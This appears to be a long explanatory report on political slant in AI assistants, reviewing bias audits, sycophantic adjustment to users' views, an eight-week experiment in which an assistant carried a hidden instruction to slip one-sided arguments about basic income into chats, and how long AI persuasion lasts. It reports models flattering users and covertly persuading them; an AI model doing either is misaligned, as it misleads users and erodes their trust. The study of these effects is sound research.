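The bookkeeper's exposure is also much smaller. If the slanted part of each answer takes her ten seconds to read, 180 mornings add up to half an hour, compared with 25 hours of CNN. Her assistant most resembles a partisan channel in what it leaves out. If she never hears that the state pays for evening courses, she can't take them into account, however open-minded she is. But if the slant affects her this way, the cause is missing information, which a single conversation with her sister could supply.

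## How often does an assistant give one user the same frame?

The example assumes that the bookkeeper's assistant has emphasised self-reliance for six months. For this to happen with a real assistant, its emphasis would have to stay the same from month to month, even after she revealed her views. She would also have to discuss unemployment with it often enough for the emphasis to become familiar.

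### Measuring a slant

Most political audits ask an assistant the kind of questions a pollster asks a voter. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put three sets of multiple-choice questions to six large language models (LLMs), the programs behind AI assistants. The largest set held 1,540 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, so the researchers could compare each answer with those of real Democrats and Republicans. All six models were closer to the Democrats on 57% to 63% of the questions, and on 70% to 77% of the 500 questions that divide the parties most.

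A model's political score depends partly on how researchers ask the questions. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight models the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 statements that places people on an economic axis and a social one. They varied the wording, answer format, option order and language in 300 combinations. Most models came out left-wing and libertarian on average, but changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on an axis from −10 to 10. A score near zero doesn't prove that a model is balanced. The smallest model scored close to the centre because its answers leaned left and right about equally often, as random answers would.

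The language of a question can also determine whether an assistant answers it. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, cites research in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian but 19% of those asked in English.

People rarely give an assistant multiple-choice questions, so *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) took requests that people had really typed, such as for an essay or a blog post, and swapped in 212 political issues. A model had a default stance on an issue if at least half of its texts took the same position, on a scale from wholly favourable to wholly unfavourable. All eight models had a default stance on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 issues, staying neutral on 69 and taking a side on 111.

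This is good evidence that a slant can persist when requests are reworded, because each issue appeared in many different requests. The threshold is low, though, so someone who asked ten times might see the stance in only five answers. Some of the issues, such as domestic violence, also have a stance that nearly everyone would want. The eight models Röttger and colleagues tested in late 2024 shared most of their stances, so switching between them would have given a user little variety.

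The bookkeeper's assistant never takes a stance on unemployment, so an audit of stances might miss its slant. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, looked for slant in emphasis and tone. They gave models the same request about paired subjects, such as socialism and capitalism. Another model checked each pair of answers for 38 slanting techniques, such as adding caveats to only one side. The seven leading models they tested scored between 25% and 47%, where 100% would mean that the checker found no difference in treatment in any pair.

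Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports scores of 95% and 96% for two of its models on its own test of even-handedness, which also uses paired requests. The two tests use different criteria, so the results don't contradict each other, but a claim that an assistant is even-handed means little unless people know which test it passed. Phan and colleagues also asked the models to argue for or against things, which is more likely to produce loaded language than an ordinary question about redundancy pay.

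A user will keep getting the same frame only if the assistant's slant stays the same over time. Grok 4.1 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the highest score for balanced emphasis among those seven models, and Grok 4.3 had the lowest. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version no longer adjusted its answers on abortion to suit liberal users, although it still adjusted them for conservative ones. Someone who uses the same product for six months may therefore see its slant change without knowing it.

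### Adjusting to the user

An assistant may also drop its usual slant once it has some information about the user's views. This is one form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Timoneda traces it to training, in which people compare a model's answers and tend to prefer agreeable ones, so the model learns to produce more of them.

Törnberg and Schimmel added one sentence about the asker's politics to the 500 most divisive questions. The share of answers closer to the Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

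The rise is smaller partly because a model that starts at 77% can't go up by more than 23 points. But Törnberg and Schimmel also think the models already treat an unidentified questioner as someone who wants a left-leaning answer. When they gave no identity and asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time. So part of the slant that auditors measure may come from the models adjusting their answers to the auditors.

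People rarely state their party before asking an assistant a question. Timoneda's test is closer to ordinary use because its scripted users reveal their views in passing over several messages. Each user then asks a political question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and presses twice for a direct answer. The test covered 7,500 conversations with six systems. On a scale from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), OpenAI's GPT averaged 8.4 with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones.

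The other five systems mostly declined to take a position on abortion, and Google's Gemma declined every time. Timoneda counted an answer as a refusal if it only described both sides. All six systems adjusted their answers to the user when the subject was pineapple on pizza, so the five didn't hold back on abortion because they were unable to agree with users. On climate change, five of the six kept to the scientific consensus whatever the user had said.

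If the bookkeeper mentions that she thinks the state does too little for unemployed people, her assistant may start to emphasise public help. The same product may emphasise self-reliance more to a neighbour who thinks benefits are too generous. Each user would then repeatedly encounter a frame they had introduced themselves.

Memory could make that frame more constant. Timoneda's systems could use only the current conversation, but many assistants can now store facts about a user or draw on earlier chats to personalise their answers. A remark the bookkeeper makes in January could still affect the answers she reads in June. Without memory, the assistant starts each conversation with no information about her, so she is more likely to get its default slant.

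### Five rounds of argument

A model may also become more likely to accept a user's argument as a conversation goes on. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly 150,000 conversations in which simulated users argued with a model for five turns. After each turn, other models judged whether the model had accepted or strengthened the user's argument. With left-wing users, it did so 48% of the time on the first turn and 82% on the fifth. With radical right users, the rate rose from 9% to 19%.

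Accepting an argument is a weaker response than changing sides. Left-wing users were also often defending positions the model already favoured. When users of every political type defended both progressive and conservative positions, acceptance still rose over the five turns, from 40% to 68% for progressive positions and from 7% to 27% for conservative ones.

Real users would probably get less agreement than this, because the researchers told the simulated ones to defend their position and keep pressing. When Elbouanani and colleagues used arguments that people had posted on Debate.org, the model had accepted only 39% of those from left-wing users by the fifth turn, and 3% of those from radical right users. A long conversation doesn't always change a model's position, either. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), eight models went through four-stage role-plays, and their average political score changed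 by only 0.61 points on a 200-point scale.

Elbouanani and colleagues tested open models from the Qwen and Llama families, which anyone can download and retrain, so the results may not hold for ChatGPT or Claude. Retraining also changed the slant. After further training on Wikipedia articles, one Qwen model was 13 percentage points more likely to accept an argument from a left-wing user than from a right-wing one. After training on articles about the same subjects from Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopaedia, it was about 1 point more likely to accept the right-wing user's argument.

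These results suggest that the assistant's slant could be strongest in its first answer in a conversation and weaken if the bookkeeper argues back. If she rarely does, she might encounter the slant more often than a user who argues.

### What agreement does to the user's own view

Repeated agreement could strengthen what people already think. Experiments on this are hard to compare because researchers use "sycophancy" to mean several things, as *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out. Some use it for accepting false claims, and others for taking the user's side in a quarrel or supporting the user's politics. Results also depend on what the agreeing assistant is compared with. If people who talk to it end up more confident than people who talk to one that challenges them, the challenge may have lowered confidence while the agreement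 had no effect.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows how confidence can grow without flattery. Participants tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers and talked to a chatbot between guesses. An ordinary GPT model behaved much like a chatbot instructed to provide examples confirming the participant's idea. Over three rounds, the confidence of the 105 people who used the ordinary model rose by an average of 5.4 points, or 0.24 SD (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.43). This SD is the standard deviation of individual changes, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the effects on liking or belief in earlier experiments.

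Examples that fit a guess feel like evidence for it, even if they would fit many other guesses equally well. The bookkeeper could have the same problem if she suspects that her manager is singling her out and asks the assistant for the signs. Each sign she recognises will make her more certain, although a manager who was merely disorganised might show most of them.

An assistant's agreement also affects how people see their own conduct. Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), ran two experiments on personal conflicts, with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people read a made-up conflict and an AI reply that either backed them or followed what most humans thought. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their lives with an agreeing or non-agreeing assistant for eight rounds. Agreement made people surer that they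 were in the right, by roughly 62% in the made-up conflicts and 25% in the real ones, and made them less willing to repair the relationship.

The smaller figure is the better guide to real use, because these people knew the other person and had probably formed an opinion before the conversation. But both comparisons include some effect of hearing disagreement, at least where the non-agreeing assistant sided with the other person.

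Steve Rathje and colleagues reported in 2025 that sycophantic AI makes people's attitudes more extreme and leaves them overconfident. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of how users judge sycophantic assistants in everyday tasks, cites their work. Extremity and confidence can change separately. Someone can move from "support" to "strongly support" and still be open to changing her mind, or stay at "support" but stop listening to objections.

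A study that compares only average attitudes could miss people's views becoming more extreme. Suppose half of a group rates unemployment benefits 4 out of 5 and the other half rates them 2. After six months with an assistant that agrees with them, the first half moves to 4.3 and the second to 1.7. The average is still 3, so the assistant seems to have had no effect, although the two halves are further apart. To detect this, researchers need to analyze people with different starting views separately or measure how far each person is from the middle of the scale.

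Such a change wouldn't be mere exposure in Zajonc's sense either, because the assistant's reasons and approval could also make people surer.

### Fifty-two conversations in six months

An assistant can frame a subject for a user only when that subject comes up. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and gives the share of American conversations with Claude that touched on politics. The table applies those figures to someone who has five conversations a day for 180 days, or 900 in all.

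| What the conversation touches on | Share of conversations | Expected number in 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | 52 |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 5 |
| Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 0.1 |

Fifty-two conversations on public issues is about two a week. They would cover many issues, and some would leave little room for a slant, since the category includes help with using government services. If this person divided them evenly among ten issues, she would have about five conversations on each. If the assistant took its usual stance on an issue in half of those conversations, the minimum Röttger and colleagues required for a default stance, she would encounter it two or three times on that issue in six months. By comparison, participants in Fazio and colleagues' text-message experiment saw some statements 16 times in about two weeks.

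Exposure is even lower under a narrower definition of politics. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used Anthropic's data for April and May 2026 and counted only conversations that were mainly about politics and public records. These made up about 0.5% of American conversations, or four to five in 900. The topic ranked 66th of 189, about as common as home furnishing. Only 3% of these conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half ended in an explanation. Any slant would therefore mostly reach people as information, which they are less likely to discount than an opinion.

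Political conversations also become more common near elections. In eight states with primary elections in May, their share rose from about 0.4% of conversations in April to 0.5%. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of American conversations touched on politics on Election Day in November, and more than 5% were about elections or voting. A user who has five conversations a day would have seven political ones in two weeks at the 10% rate, instead of the usual four. The extra conversations would add little to the six-month total, but they would come just before people vote, when even a short-lived effect could matter.

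Use for elections seems to be growing. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reported that election-related activity made up just over 1% of total use in the weeks before that year's presidential vote. That figure covered all of the company's products over several weeks, so it can't be compared directly with one for a single day on Claude in 2026.

An average doesn't show how many political conversations the heaviest users of that kind have, though they are the people most likely to be affected. In a group of 100 users with 900 conversations each, an average of 52 political conversations could mean that everyone has 52, or that ten people have 340 each and the other 90 have 20 each. Anthropic's figures can't distinguish these cases because they are shares of conversations, not of people. They also give more weight to heavy users, so a programmer who starts 50 conversations a day about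 code lowers the political share without changing anyone else's exposure.

The bookkeeper has only about one conversation a day. At the average share, 180 conversations would include about ten on public issues of any kind, so she would have to be very unusual to see the slant on unemployment every morning. The 180 exposures assumed so far are therefore a maximum. The eight-week experiment also showed that setting up an assistant to bring up one subject doesn't guarantee exposure.

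These counts could be too low for a frame that isn't tied to a political issue. Work and school are the main things people ask Claude about. Business operations, homework, promotional writing and starting a business each account for more than 3.5% of American conversations, or over 31 in 900. An assistant that tends to treat problems as the individual's to fix could do so in conversations about a difficult manager, back pain or a marriage, none of which would count as political. If it did so in a third of 900 conversations, the user would encounter that frame 300 times.

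Audits of assistants' answers on abortion, capitalism and gun control provide little evidence on whether assistants have such habits. Even if they do, the bookkeeper would mostly encounter this one in advice about her own life. It would affect her view of unemployment benefits only if its influence extended from what she thinks she should do to what she thinks other people are owed.

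## What happened when an assistant argued one side for eight weeks?

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what a company could achieve if it were more discreet. In an eight-week experiment, they measured how often stealth persuasion reached people and how much it changed their views.

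### How the experiment worked

In early summer 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Only 4,423 signed up, fewer than one in a thousand. About half of those who went on to the main experiment were registered Democrats, compared with 39% of voters in the three states.

The assistant looked and worked much like ChatGPT, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode. By default, it ran on DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, but users could switch to Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another assistant could give the new one a summary of their preferences.

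For the first four weeks, participants earned money for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. The researchers then randomly divided the 3,160 most active people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used an assistant with a hidden instruction about universal basic income, and the other 1,738 used the same assistant without it. At the end, 632 of those 1,738 also had one overt conversation about basic income. Everyone earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

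Under the hidden instruction, the assistant criticized basic income to its supporters and praised it to its opponents. For the 99 neutral people, the researchers chose criticism or praise at random. The assistant was supposed to mention the policy briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted, for instance when someone asked about jobs or taxes. If the mention came in the last paragraph of a reply and a second model judged it forced, the platform deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

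The researchers chose basic income partly because American politicians seldom discuss it, so many voters haven't settled on a view. It is also relevant to everyday questions about work and money. And AI companies have an interest in it as a response to job losses, which makes it a more realistic target for a slanted assistant than abortion.

Participants answered three questions on five-point scales: whether the government should provide a basic income, whether it should pay every adult citizen about $1,500 a month, and whether everyone should be guaranteed enough to live on. The researchers counted any movement towards the side the assistant had argued as positive, so a supporter who became less favourable to the policy and an opponent who became more favourable both added to the effect instead of cancelling each other out.

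### About two mentions in 65 conversations

The stealth group had 92,308 conversations, or about 65 per person. That is slightly more than one a day, close to the bookkeeper's habit. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of these conversations, so the average person encountered the subject about twice in eight weeks.

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to see at least one mention, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested questions about money and the economy to the home page. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen a mention. At the earlier pace, reaching that many people would have taken 11 more weeks.

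Some of the mentions didn't clearly argue the assigned side. The researchers counted an average of 1.2 conversations per person that did. The sentences naming basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical stealth conversation, so the average member of the group read roughly 65 words of argument in two months.

Other subjects would have given the assistant even fewer chances to argue one side. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. Immigration came up in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

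### The effect on people's views

The table compares the effect of eight weeks with the stealth assistant and the effect of the single overt conversation.

| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on views of basic income | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
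| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

A shift of 0.05 points is equivalent to one person in 20 moving up one step while nobody else moves. The result is only just statistically significant. The lower end of the interval is zero, and the researchers used a one-sided test. Unlike Porcaro and colleagues in the music study, they had committed to a direction before collecting any results, so the one-sided test is easier to defend.

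The upper end of the interval is more useful than the lower end because it implies that the stealth assistant probably shifted the average user's attitudes by less than 0.1 SD.

The researchers also asked one of the three questions every week. The seven weekly estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, with no clear growth, and none was distinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence against a slow build-up. Each estimate has a margin of error of at least 0.03 SD either way, about as large as the whole final effect, so a gradual climb from zero to 0.034 SD could easily have gone undetected. Exposure also came late, with almost half of the people who ever saw a mention seeing their first one in the last three weeks.

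### The people who did get the message

The 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes people the assistant never reached. Among people who completed the final survey, being in the stealth group raised the chance of having at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.067, and the researchers' more exact figure is 0.068 SD (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14). The division assumes that mentions which didn't argue the assigned side had no effect. If they had some effect, 0.068 is slightly too high.

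Even people who got the message moved about a fifth as far as people who had the overt conversation, so the message's rarity explains only part of the difference between the two methods.

The assistant's models were persuasive enough to shift views in a single conversation. In a separate test with 1,000 people, one open conversation about basic income moved views by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found Claude models the most persuasive of seven. However, only 28% of participants in the eight-week experiment ever switched to Claude.

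Length accounts for some of the remaining difference. In the overt conversation, the sentences naming basic income came to about 212 words. People in the stealth group who had any persuasive conversations had two or three on average, which adds up to roughly 150 words. They read around two thirds as much argument but shifted only a fifth as far. However, they read it in short pieces, days or weeks apart, while thinking about something else. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) attributes AI's advantage over canvassers and champion debaters to how much information it can supply quickly, and a passing remark is too short to supply much.

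Timing also matters, because the researchers measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation. About a quarter of those who completed the final survey had had a conversation in the previous 24 hours where basic income could naturally have come up. Among them, the stealth effect was 0.099 SD, or 0.14 SD for those who had received the message. When the researchers widened the window to a week, the first figure dropped to 0.059 SD. These comparisons are less reliable than the main one because people decided when to talk about money, but they fit earlier evidence on news frames, in which the most recent message often had the most influence.

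### Did more mentions do more?

If repetition builds up an effect, people who encountered the argument more often should have moved further. But people who encountered it often also differ in other ways from those who encountered it rarely, so the researchers predicted each person's exposure from their conversations in the first four weeks. They reran those conversations with the hidden instruction and counted how often the assistant raised basic income. The treatment couldn't have influenced this prediction.

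In the stealth group, the third of people with the most predicted openings did have more persuasive conversations than the third with the fewest, averaging 1.87 versus 0.78. But the people with more predicted openings were no more persuaded. For each standard deviation of extra predicted exposure, the effect changed by −0.003 SD (95% confidence interval −0.045 to 0.038).

Velez and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the message had little effect even when users received it. The experiment could have ruled out a steep rise with repetition, but the doses were too similar to rule out a modest one. If every persuasive conversation added the same amount, each would account for about 0.028 SD (0.034 SD from an average of 1.2 conversations), and the top third should have moved about 0.03 SD further than the bottom third. With only a third of the sample in each group, the margin of error on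 that difference would be nearly 0.09 SD either way.

The study also provides little evidence about the inverted U. In laboratory experiments, liking often peaked at around ten exposures, and hardly any participants here can have had that many through the assistant.

### The side experiment on social media

A smaller trial in July, during the first four weeks, comes closer to what the bookkeeper experiences. The researchers randomly gave the 4,423 enrolled people one of two versions of the assistant and paid them to discuss social media with it. One version argued that social media is good for mental health and left out the harms unless the user raised them. The other gave both sides about equal weight.

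On five questions about social media, people who used the one-sided version ended up 0.168 SD more favourable than those who used the balanced one (95% confidence interval 0.095 to 0.240). Three weeks later the difference was 0.101 SD. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD from the fifth week to the eighth. By the ninth week it was 0.03 SD, which could have been due to chance.

Mere exposure can't easily explain this result. The researchers paid both groups to discuss the same topic, so both should have become about equally familiar with social media. Only the selection of facts and arguments differed, and it produced an effect about five times as large as that of eight weeks of passing remarks.

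The selection changed some answers much more than others. Agreement that scientists consider social media harmful to mental health fell by 0.19 SD, and agreement that too much of it harms young people by 0.18 SD. Support for banning under-16s from social media fell by only 0.05 SD, which could be chance. The change in the belief about scientists also lasted best, with agreement still about 0.1 SD lower after eight weeks. As with the bookkeeper's belief about retraining, only a fraction of the change in belief seems to have carried over to support for the policy.

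The researchers didn't preregister this trial, and they told participants to discuss the subject. The bookkeeper, though, brings it up herself when she asks about job cuts. The slant then shapes the whole answer to a question she cares about, whereas a line about basic income at the end of an answer about taxes is easy to skip.

### What users noticed

Although this assistant was restrained, the stealth group agreed slightly more than the unmodified assistant's users that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.128 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.120 SD). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it to a friend and to keep using it (by 0.113 SD each).

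All four differences were barely statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. If the estimates are accurate, the differences are more than three times as large as the shift in views. A company whose assistant argued one side might lose some of its users' goodwill before it changed many minds.

On the other hand, the stealth group trusted the assistant as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. Continued use may not mean much when people are paid $4 a week for it. Participants had also agreed at the start to a study in which they might encounter persuasive information, so they were probably more watchful than ordinary customers.

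Overt persuasion was far more obvious. People who had the overt conversation were 1.55 SD more likely than those who chatted about autumn to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them. The researchers also took 437 opening messages from the stealth conversations and generated an openly persuasive reply to each. A program trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the stealthy reply higher 67% of the time. More forceful persuasion would therefore have worked better on those who stayed, but it might have led more people to leave.

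### Does mentioning a policy make people like it?

The experiment was about argument, but it is also a rough test of mere exposure, because every insertion named basic income. If naming the policy makes users like it more, the mention should strengthen the effect of arguments for it and weaken the effect of arguments against it.

Call the effect of the argument *a* and the effect of the mention *m*. Measured towards the side the assistant argued, the two effects would be

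arguing for basic income: *a* + *m*

arguing against it: *a* − *m*

The researchers found that opponents who read arguments for the policy shifted by 0.057 SD, and supporters who read arguments against it shifted by 0.022 SD. Solving for the two unknowns gives *a* ≈ 0.040 for the argument and *m* ≈ 0.018 for the mention. On this reading, the argument accounted for about two thirds of the shift in the first group, and the mention offset almost half of the argument's effect in the second.

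#### Earlier evidence on names and mentions

Kam and Zechmeister (2013), in *Name Recognition and Candidate Support*, showed in three laboratory experiments that recognising a candidate's name can affect support for that candidate. In *Headlines win elections*, Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues tested the effect of names that people had no reason to pay attention to. Participants paged through 40 issues of an invented newspaper to follow share prices, and could earn a bonus for picking the best share. Every headline contained the name Smith or Jones, and in most of the experiments one of the two names appeared in 95% of headlines. When later asked to choose a national leader, participants tended to vote for the name they had seen more often.

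The exception was an experiment with decidedly negative news, in which neither name had a clear advantage. Zajonc and colleagues had predicted something similar in the experiment with the portraits of "scientists" and "criminals", reasoning that a bad label would roughly cancel the benefit of exposure, so ratings would stay flat instead of falling. Repeated praise should therefore move people more than repeated criticism, as in the basic-income results.

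They also found that an unpleasant setting alone doesn't cancel the effect. In an experiment they cite, people sat on uncomfortable stools in hot cubicles that smelled of formaldehyde, and being exposed to something up to 50 times still didn't lower their ratings of it. The bad association has to be with the thing itself, as when an assistant remarks on the cost of basic income.

Repeated exposure to messages about an issue can also make people's attitudes to it more negative. In *Effects of Message Repetition and Negativity on Credibility Judgments and Political Attitudes*, Ernst, Kühne and Wirth (2017) varied how often people saw campaign posters and how negative the posters were. Repeating the negative posters had this effect, apparently because people found the claims less credible.

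#### Why the gap proves little

The simplest rival explanation is that the policy came up more often in one group than in the other. The assistant could work in arguments for basic income more easily than arguments against it. People given favourable arguments had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned the policy, compared with 1.8 for those given opposing arguments. If the effect were proportional to the number of mentions, 0.057 SD in the first group would imply about 0.034 SD in the second. That would account for more than half of the gap between the two groups' effects.

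The arguments weren't equally strong either. Insertions in favour of basic income often argued for it directly, while those against often acknowledged its benefits before expressing doubts, so some supporters may have read as much praise as criticism.

The groups also differed in their initial views, because the researchers chose each person's side based on what that person already thought. The overt conversation moved supporters by 0.42 SD and opponents by only 0.22 SD, so supporters were not simply more stubborn. Ruling out that obvious alternative slightly favours mere mention as the explanation, but the weaker arguments and the smaller dose could still explain the result.

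The gap could also be due to chance. The researchers don't report a margin of error for it, but the sizes of the two groups suggest roughly 0.07 SD either way, which is twice the gap of 0.035 SD. Chance alone would often produce a gap that large even if the assistant had been equally persuasive in both directions. The researchers also thought of this comparison only after seeing the data, and if a sample is split in enough ways, some split is likely to show a gap by chance.

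Finally, the surveys also exposed people without the hidden instruction to basic income, asking those who answered every survey about it around 13 times over the eight weeks. Two more mentions from an assistant would bring the total to about 15. By the logarithmic rule, those two mentions would add only about a fifth of the effect of a doubling, so even a strong mere-exposure effect could barely show up in this comparison.

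A proper test would include an assistant that mentions basic income just as often without taking a side, randomly assign people to each side regardless of their prior views, and leave weekly reminders out of the surveys.

### How many people would settle it?

The experiment was too small to detect an effect of 0.034 SD reliably. Its standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary from one sample to the next, was 0.018 SD. By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. That requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, as MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains. Here that is 2.8 × 0.018, or about 0.05 SD.

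An estimate smaller than this can still be significant, because the usual two-sided test requires only 1.96 standard errors. But if the true effect is 0.034 SD, an experiment of this size would give a significant result a little less than half the time.

To get to 80%, the standard error has to fall to 0.034 / 2.8, or about 0.012 SD. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, so the 2,566 people who completed the final survey would have to become

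2,566 × (0.018 / 0.01214)² ≈ 5,600

About 81% of participants completed that survey, so the researchers would need to start with roughly 6,900 people. With the one-sided test they registered, it would be enough for about 4,400 people to complete the survey.

The required sample is this large mostly because the message didn't reach everyone in the stealth group. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, notes that if only half of the group assigned to treatment gets it, the trial needs four times as many people. If everyone in the stealth group had received the argument and moved by 0.068 SD, about 1,400 completers would have been enough.

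The effect of mere mention would be even harder to detect. If *m* is about 0.018 SD, a trial comparing neutral mentions with no mentions would need roughly 21,000 completers at the same precision. An effect that small would matter little to any one user, but it might matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

### Which way the limits cut

Several features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than in ordinary life. Voters had weak views on the subject, it came up more often than most political topics, and the researchers paid people to talk and nudged them towards economics. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election.

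Other features of the study limited how persuasive the assistant could be. It could argue only once per conversation, in a sentence or two. The researchers changed its instructions but did not train it to persuade or give it biased sources, as a determined company might. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks when the arguments started. It also always argued against their existing views, whereas a real assistant with a fixed slant would agree with many of its users.

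Eight weeks is long for an experiment but short compared with habitual use. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the first effect was so small (0.034 SD), so there is no evidence on whether the effect lasted.

The bookkeeper's assistant also differs from the stealth assistant in that it leaves something out instead of adding something to otherwise normal answers. Users can find added text forced or delete it from the last paragraph, but they can't do either with an omission. Of the two trials, only the one on social media tested an assistant that withheld one side, and it lasted nine days.

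## How long does the effect of one AI session last, and do effects add up?

Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant gave her a one-sided answer about unemployment benefits on the first of every month. If the effect of each answer wore off within a week, six months of answers would shift her views about as much as a single answer would. If some of the effect lasted until the next answer, the effects could add up.

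### One month and ten months later

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models about a political issue. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model instructed to persuade them of it. They could leave after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

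Compared with a control group, people moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's position. Those who initially disagreed with it moved 15.2 points.

Talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further, or 41% more, than reading a 200-word message from it. That implies about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message. A month later, 36% or 42% of the conversation's immediate effect remained, depending on the set of issues, so a shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about four.

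A later study followed people for much longer. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted the people whom AI and human experts had tried to persuade in their contest. Of these, 2,782 gave their views again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), about 14% of the original. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

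People who answer the same question twice within minutes may change their answer out of politeness to the researchers, but politeness can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. AI also persuaded people to give more to a children's charity, but about four and a half months later the researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new donation.

### Eighteen weeks after an argument about kidneys

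In a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo in Canada, *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) measured participants' attitudes at several points after one conversation with a chatbot about whether people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys. Most participants had probably never thought much about the topic. The chatbot argued in favour in one of four ways: by appealing to the general good, to moral duty or to emotion, or by telling a story. A control group wrote a paragraph explaining their own view.

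Right after the conversation, people who had talked to the chatbot had shifted 0.42 SD more than the control group. The difference was 0.26 SD after a week, 0.14 SD after seven weeks and 0.13 SD after 18 weeks. The last two differences could easily be due to chance.

Sheen nevertheless concludes that some change persisted at 18 weeks, because people who had talked to the chatbot still rated kidney markets higher than they had at the start (4.27 against 3.95 on a nine-point scale). The control group's average had hardly moved. But a reliable change in one group and none in the other doesn't establish a reliable difference between the groups. By 18 weeks the sample had shrunk from 632 people to 350, with 85 of them in the control group. The data are consistent with about a third of the effect surviving, but also with none of it surviving.

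Stories were the only style with a detectable effect at seven weeks, and it was barely significant (*p* = .045). With four styles tested, this is weak evidence.

The chatbot also ran on an old model, GPT-3.5. It had only a few turns and kept each message under 100 words, so the whole exchange took about four minutes. A current model would probably have had a larger initial effect, but we can't tell from Sheen's results whether a larger effect would also fade more slowly.

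### Some effects fade within a week

How quickly an effect fades seems to depend on what the conversation changed. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats spent five minutes talking to a chatbot about how Republicans think about environmental policy. They felt warmer towards Republicans than did people who had chatted about cats and dogs, but only about 21% of the effect remained a week later.

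At the other extreme, *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people in which reflective conversations with an AI made them more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The effect was just as large after 14 days. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also found that the effect had not faded after two weeks, but it had only about 50 participants.

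*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared an AI tutor with a textbook for correcting misconceptions. The tutor worked better at first. Two months later its advantage had shrunk, but both groups still did better than a control group.

The table puts these figures next to those from the one-sided social-media assistant that Velez and colleagues tested.

| What the conversation changed | Time since | Share of the effect left |
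|---|---|---|
| Democrats' warmth towards Republicans | 1 week | 21% |
| Views on kidney markets | 1 week | about 60% |
| Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | about 100% |
| Views on social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Views on UK political issues | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Views on kidney markets | 18 weeks | about 30%, possibly none |
| Views on UK policies | about 10 months | 14% |

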